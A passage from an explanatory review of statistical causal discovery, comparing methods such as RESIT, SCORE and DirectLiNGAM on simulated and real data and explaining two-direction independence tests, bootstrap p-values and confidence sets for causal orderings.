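| Cancelling effects | A direct effect exactly offsets an indirect one | SCORE, DAS, NoGAM and one other method improved |

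The table leaves out DirectLiNGAM, which Montagna and colleagues evaluated separately on non-Gaussian data. Results improve with cancelling effects because the cancellation makes the graph effectively sparser without changing the causal order, and sparse graphs are easier to recover.

RESIT failed under confounding and measurement error, as expected of a method that relies on independent residuals. Its failure in the linear scenario is more surprising, because its theory covers linear functions with non-Gaussian noise. In the 2014 simulations, RESIT recovered much of the order in such graphs, but those graphs had only about one arrow per variable, so the higher density here may explain the difference.

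Montagna and colleagues explain RESIT's good result on post-nonlinear data by citing Zhang and Hyvärinen's proof that independent residuals can identify the causal direction in such models. The proof can only partly explain the result, because Zhang and Hyvärinen's method first undoes the distortion of the effect and RESIT does not.

Finding the right order was not enough to recover the graph. With hidden confounders, the pruning step kept false arrows between variables that merely shared a cause. With measurement error, even SCORE, DAS and NoGAM produced graphs only slightly better than random ones. PC did well on small, sparse graphs but worse than random on these large, dense ones.

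Montagna and colleagues suggest that score matching is robust because a variable's slope contains one term for its own noise and another for each of its effects. Sinks therefore tend to have the smallest slopes, even when the model is wrong. But slopes also depend on the units, and variables with large variances have small slopes. Montagna and colleagues report rescaling the data for the linear scenario, where they had noticed high varsortability. In the other scenarios, variances that increase from cause to effect may have contributed to the good results.

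The tuning also used information that an analyst with real data would not have. When a setting could not be chosen without knowing the true graph, each method was run with the best value for each dataset.

### Protein signals in human cells

These papers share a real dataset from a 2005 study by Karen Sachs and colleagues, who measured signalling molecules in individual human cells. They also intervened by chemically disturbing some of the molecules, but the comparisons below use only the 853 observations without interventions. Each method's output is compared with a consensus graph of 11 variables and 17 arrows.

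| Source | Method | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolland and colleagues | SCORE | 12 | 45 |
| Rolland and colleagues | CAM | 12 | 55 |
| Reisach and colleagues (2023) | PC | 11.4 | 43.7 |
| Reisach and colleagues (2023) | FGES | 12.8 | 48.4 |
| Reisach and colleagues (2023) | Sorting by R² | 14.4 | 48.1 |
| Reisach and colleagues (2023) | Sorting by variance | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Reisach and colleagues (2023) | Random order | 16.2 | 52.6 |
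| Reisach and colleagues (2023) | No arrows | 17 | 53 |

The 2023 figures for the first five methods are averages over 30 resampled datasets. PC and FGES received credit for the correct direction whenever they left an edge undirected. The methods differ much less than in the simulations. SCORE, which clearly beat variance sorting on simulated graphs, has almost the same SID as variance sorting here, and CAM's SID is slightly worse than that of a graph with no arrows.

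The variances contain little information about this graph. Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of 0.57 in 2021, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. R²-sortability was higher, at 0.82, but sorting by R² still did not produce a good graph. One dataset cannot show what is typical, and Reisach and colleagues call the usual level of R²-sortability in real data an open question. They recommend reporting R²-sortability in benchmarks and including the sorting rule as a baseline.

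## Testing both directions and declining to answer

Most of the methods in these comparisons always return an answer, even when the data fit none of the models they consider. An analyst can instead test the model in each direction at a fixed significance level and name a cause only when exactly one direction passes. Hoyer and colleagues did this in their 2008 simulations. Later researchers mostly dropped the threshold and chose the direction with the larger p-value or the weaker dependence. In a September 2026 review, Prakash and colleagues found that the R package pcalg and the Causal Discovery Toolbox return a single direction with no measure of uncertainty. Other packages print a p-value for each direction and leave the user to interpret them.

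### Four possible outcomes

| ANM from X to Y | ANM from Y to X | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Rejected | X is the cause | X is the length of an Old Faithful eruption, Y the wait after it |
| Rejected | Passes | Y is the cause | The same data with X and Y swapped |
| Rejected | Rejected | None, because the model is probably wrong | The wait before an eruption and the length of that eruption |
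| Passes | Passes | None, because the direction is not identifiable or the sample is too small | Linear Gaussian data |

The outcome depends on the significance level. For the German weather stations, both directions fail at the 2% level, so the method gives no answer. At the 1% level, only the direction from temperature to altitude fails, so the method identifies altitude as the cause.

In return, the threshold limits how often the procedure names the wrong cause. Suppose an ANM holds from X to Y and the test wrongly rejects a correct model 5% of the time. The procedure can name Y as the cause only if it rejects the correct model, so it does this at most 5% of the time at any sample size. With plenty of data, it almost always rejects the wrong direction, so about 95% of datasets give the right answer and 5% give none. Running two tests requires no correction, because only rejecting the correct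 model can lead to a wrong answer. But the limit holds only if the model is correct and the p-values are valid.

### A test that allows for the fitting step

P-values from shuffled residuals are not valid in general, because shuffling treats the residuals as if they were the true noise (Sen and Sen, 2013, *On Testing Independence and Goodness-of-fit in Linear Models*). If the true noise is independent of X, shuffling it among the observations does not change its joint distribution with X. Shuffling the residuals does change their joint distribution with X, because the regression that produced them was fitted to the original pairs of X and Y. For example, the residuals from a least-squares line have exactly zero covariance with X, but shuffled residuals usually do not. A larger sample does not remove the problem, because Sen and Sen proved that HSIC times the sample size has a different limiting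 distribution for residuals than for the true noise.

Their solution is a bootstrap, which creates artificial datasets that satisfy the model and repeats the regression on each one:

1. Fit the regression to the real data and subtract the average from the residuals.
2. Draw n values of X and, separately, n residuals, both with replacement. The separate draws make the two independent.
3. Add each residual to the fitted curve at the X drawn with it, which gives an artificial Y.
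4. Fit the regression again to the artificial data and compute the HSIC between X and the new residuals.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times shows how large HSIC tends to be when the model is correct but the curve has to be estimated. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose HSIC is at least as large as the original dataset's.

The test jointly checks that the function has the assumed form and that the noise is independent of X. A rejection does not show which assumption is false, since a bend in the function that the regression misses also makes the residuals depend on X. Ni therefore advises analysts to assess the fit and the independence together. Sen and Sen proved that, as the sample grows, the test rejects correct models at the chosen rate and detects any violation of either assumption.

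The test can miss large violations in small samples. In one simulation with four predictors, the spread of the noise depended strongly on one of them. At the 5% level, the test detected this in 41% of samples of 100 and 90% of samples of 200. The test also loses power as the number of predictors grows. When Sen and Sen left the product of two predictors out of a regression on 100 observations, the test detected the omission 89% of the time with two predictors in total, 55% with four and 19% with six. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a model when the sample is small.

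The proof covers least-squares regression on a fixed list of known functions, such as x and x², but not Gaussian process regression, random forests or neural networks, which analysts often use to fit ANMs.

### Straight lines fitted to curved data

Prakash and colleagues applied this test in both directions and compared the results with DirectLiNGAM. For each of six settings, they simulated 100 datasets of 3,000 observations in which X was the cause. Both methods fitted straight lines. In three settings, the effect depended on the difference between X and a fixed point, raised to a power with its sign kept, so an exponent of 1 gave a straight line. In the other three, the relationship was linear and X was Gaussian, but the shape of the noise varied.

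| Data | Two tests: correct | Two tests: wrong | Two tests: no answer | DirectLiNGAM: correct | DirectLiNGAM: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Exponent 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Exponent 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Clearly non-Gaussian noise | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Slightly non-Gaussian noise | 70% | 0% | 30% | 96% | 4% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 55% |

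With an exponent of 1.5, DirectLiNGAM inferred the wrong direction in every dataset. A bootstrap, which resamples the observations, reruns DirectLiNGAM and counts how often each direction comes out, gave the wrong direction 100% support. Every run fits the same unsuitable straight-line model, so this support shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. The two-test procedure rejected both directions.

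With Gaussian noise, where the direction is not identifiable, DirectLiNGAM did no better than chance. The bootstrap was more informative, with average support of 43% for one direction and 57% for the other. The two-test procedure accepted both directions in every dataset.

When the noise was slightly non-Gaussian, the two-test procedure avoided DirectLiNGAM's four wrong answers by declining to answer, but it also gave up 26 correct ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer would lead to a harmful treatment, but not if the result only decides which experiment to run first.

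### Sample sizes at which the wrong direction survives

With 3,000 observations, the test could reject a straight-line fit in both directions. With fewer, it may reject only the true direction, and the procedure then returns the wrong cause. In the earlier example Y = X + 0.1X² + N, straight-line regression leaves four times as much dependence in the true direction as in the wrong one, so rejecting the wrong direction takes about four times as much data. The table gives approximate rejection rates at the 5% level for an ideal test designed to detect exactly this dependence.

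| Observations | Rejects the true direction | Rejects the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 11% |
| 500 | 89% | 35% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 97% |

With 500 observations, the procedure would often reject the true direction and accept the wrong one. An HSIC test would need more data to reach the same rates because it is not designed for this particular dependence, but it would also reject the true direction before the wrong one. Adding X² to the regression solves the problem in this example because the true direction then fits.

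### Three Tübingen pairs

Prakash and colleagues also tried both methods on three Tübingen pairs that looked roughly linear, again fitting straight lines. In two, a ball rolls along a track past two sensors, and its initial speed affects its later speed. In the third, daily temperature affects ground-level ozone concentration in Chaumont, Switzerland.

| Pair | Observations | DirectLiNGAM | Bootstrap support for the wrong direction | Two tests |
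|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ball track | 94 | Wrong | 61% | Correct |
| Second ball track | 202 | Wrong | 61% | No answer, neither direction rejected |
| Temperature and ozone | 365 | Wrong | 52% | No answer, both directions rejected |

Three hand-picked pairs cannot show how accurate either method is. Even the one correct answer did not hold consistently when Prakash and colleagues resampled the first ball-track dataset and repeated both tests. They got the correct direction in 62% of the resamples and rejected both directions in 29%. Their confidence intervals for such percentages cover only the error from using a limited number of resamples, so running more resamples narrows the intervals without adding evidence about the causal direction.

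### Testing the linear model on 99 pairs

It is also possible to test whether a linear model fits at all, without choosing a direction. Schkoda and Drton (2023), in *Goodness-of-fit tests for linear non-Gaussian structural equation models*, use the fact that linear models restrict the moments of the data, such as variances and averages of cubes. For two variables with mean zero, we can arrange the second and third moments like this:

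| | | |
|---|---|---|
| E(X²) | E(XY) | E(Y²) |
| E(X³) | E(X²Y) | E(XY²) |
| E(X²Y) | E(XY²) | E(Y³) |

If Y = aX + N, the determinant of this table is zero because all three rows are combinations of the same two lists of numbers. The cause X contributes a multiple of (1, a, a²) to each row, and the noise contributes a multiple of (0, 0, 1). The determinant is also zero if Y is the cause. For the curved example Y = X + 0.1X² + N, after subtracting the average of Y, the determinant is about −0.04, so a large enough sample would reveal the curve. Schkoda and Drton derive similar conditions for linear models with a confounder, but these involve moments up to the sixth, which are hard to estimate from small samples.

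They applied the tests to 99 Tübingen pairs. At the 5% level, their main version accepted a linear model without a confounder for 53 pairs and a linear model with one confounder for 78. Two other versions accepted the model without a confounder for 50 and 77 pairs, and an older method that checks whether the estimated noise terms are independent accepted it for only 13. Because the count depends heavily on the test, we can't conclude that about half of the pairs are linear.

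The linear model for temperature and ozone became acceptable only when it included a confounder. Prakash and colleagues suggest that their procedure may have rejected both directions because of a hidden confounder.

### Confidence sets for causal orderings

In *Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings*, Wang, Kolar and Drton (2023) extend the approach to many variables. A causal ordering lists the variables so that none comes before its causes. To test an ordering, they regress each variable after the first on all the earlier ones and check whether the residuals are independent of those earlier variables. The 95% confidence set contains every ordering that passes. If the model is correct and the sample is large, any particular correct ordering has at least a 95% chance of being in the set.

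With two variables, the set can contain one direction, the other, both or neither, the same four outcomes as before. An empty set means that no ordering fits. Wang and colleagues decided against building the set around a single best estimate, which would ensure it was never empty, because an empty set is a sign that the analyst should try a method with weaker assumptions.

Each ordering of 12 variables requires 11 tests, so the threshold for each test must be stricter. An ordering stays in the 95% set only if all 11 p-values are at least about 0.0047. There are 479 million such orderings, too many to test one by one, so the algorithm builds them from the front and abandons an ordering as soon as one of its tests fails. It can also reuse results, because each test depends only on which variables come earlier, not their order. These shortcuts make problems with about 20 variables feasible.

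Wang and colleagues applied the method to the daily stock returns of 12 industries. DirectLiNGAM put utilities first, and so did every ordering in the 95% set. The set contained more than 10,000 orderings, about one in 45,000 of those possible, and they differed in where they placed other industries. DirectLiNGAM placed manufacturing before chemicals, which implies that chemicals have no effect on manufacturing. The 90% confidence interval for this effect, which allows for the other orderings in the set, had three separate parts: zero, 0.268 to 0.413, and 0.980 to 1.093.

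A set of accepted orderings can be small because the data are informative, or because the model is wrong and the tests have begun to reject orderings. In the second case, the last ordering left may also be wrong and remain only because the sample is too small to reject it, as in the example with 500 observations.

### A faster test and what it misses

Testing so many regressions with HSIC would take too long, so Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure. They apply several functions, such as the square, cube and sine, to each predictor and compute the covariance of each result with the residuals. The test statistic is the largest absolute covariance, and they compute its p-value with a bootstrap that keeps the predictors fixed. In a simulation with 45 variables and 2,025 observations, the test took 0.6 seconds per regression, compared with 94 seconds for Sen and Sen's test.

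In these simulations, Sen and Sen's test also rejected some correct models too often. With 45 variables, about 117 observations and noise from a skewed gamma distribution, it rejected the correct model 19% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The faster test stayed close to 10%. Wang and colleagues suspect that Sen and Sen's test rejects too often partly because its bootstrap resamples the predictors as well as the residuals.

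However, the faster test cannot detect every kind of dependence. In the earlier uniform example, Y = X + N, the backward residual averages zero at every value of Y, but its range changes with Y. Its covariance with any function of Y is therefore zero, so the test cannot reject the wrong direction at any sample size. HSIC detects this dependence because it applies functions to the residuals as well as to the predictor.

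This weakness matters even more for nonlinear ANMs. Wang and colleagues extend their method to these models by regressing on a growing number of basis functions, and they prove that a correct ordering still has the intended chance of being in the set. But with two variables, once the fitted curve matches the average of X at every value of Y, the backward residual averages zero at each Y. The test then has almost nothing to detect, so the set will usually contain both directions. The proof still holds, because a set containing both orderings includes the correct one. Their separate theorem about rejecting wrong orderings requires the covariance to be large enough.

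### What carries over to nonlinear models

Most of the evidence for the two-test procedure comes from linear models. Prakash and colleagues also simulated the post-nonlinear model Y = tanh(log X + N), again with 100 datasets of 3,000 observations. When they gave the procedure the correct form of both functions, it found the right cause every time. When they replaced one or both functions with a straight line, it rejected both directions every time.

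The form of the functions was known in this experiment, but an analyst who fits an ANM to real data usually has to learn the curve. Prakash and colleagues did not study how to choose or tune such regressions. The four outcomes mean the same thing for any ANM, but the 5% limit on wrong answers requires valid p-values. Sen and Sen's proof does not guarantee valid p-values for a flexible regression, and their theory does not cover post-nonlinear models. The procedure may reject the true direction simply because a flexible regression fits poorly.

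### Guarantees without a fixed sample size

If a method always names a direction, no fixed sample size makes a wrong answer unlikely for every LiNGAM model. In the Gaussian case, the models Y = 2X + N and X = 0.4Y + M have the same joint distribution. If we make the noise in each model very slightly non-Gaussian, both become identifiable. But for any fixed sample size, we can make the change so small that data from the two models look practically the same. Suppose a method names X as the cause with probability q on such data. It is wrong with probability q if Y is the cause and about 1 − q if X is the cause, so for at least one of the two models, its chance of error is about a half or more.

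Konstantin Genin and Conor Mayo-Wilson studied which weaker guarantees are still possible, in papers from 2020 and 2024 that Prakash and colleagues cite. They call a causal direction statistically decidable if, for any chosen error rate, some method stays within that rate at every sample size and eventually finds the right direction. Such a method must be able to decline to answer, and nobody can say in advance how much data it will need before it answers. Another of their guarantees, progressive solvability, allows a method to name a direction early and retract it as evidence accumulates.

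The two-test procedure follows the first of these ideas. In the simulation with slightly non-Gaussian noise, it returned no answer for 30 datasets and never returned a wrong one. But like the 5% limit, decidability depends on the assumption that the true mechanism belongs to the model class.

### Wrong models that pass both tests

Declining to answer helps only when the data reveal a problem. The triangular example, in which Y causes X, has exactly the joint distribution of a linear model from X to Y. A valid test at the 5% level therefore accepts the direction from X to Y 95% of the time at any sample size. With enough data, an HSIC test also rejects the true direction. The two-test procedure then selects the wrong cause in about 95% of samples, and a confidence set based on HSIC would usually contain only the wrong ordering. Schkoda and Drton's test would not detect the error either, because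 the data satisfy a linear model exactly.

Testing both directions also fails to detect some hidden causes and selection effects, as in the earlier examples of the barometer that seems to cause the wind and the Gaussian data without negative values of Y.
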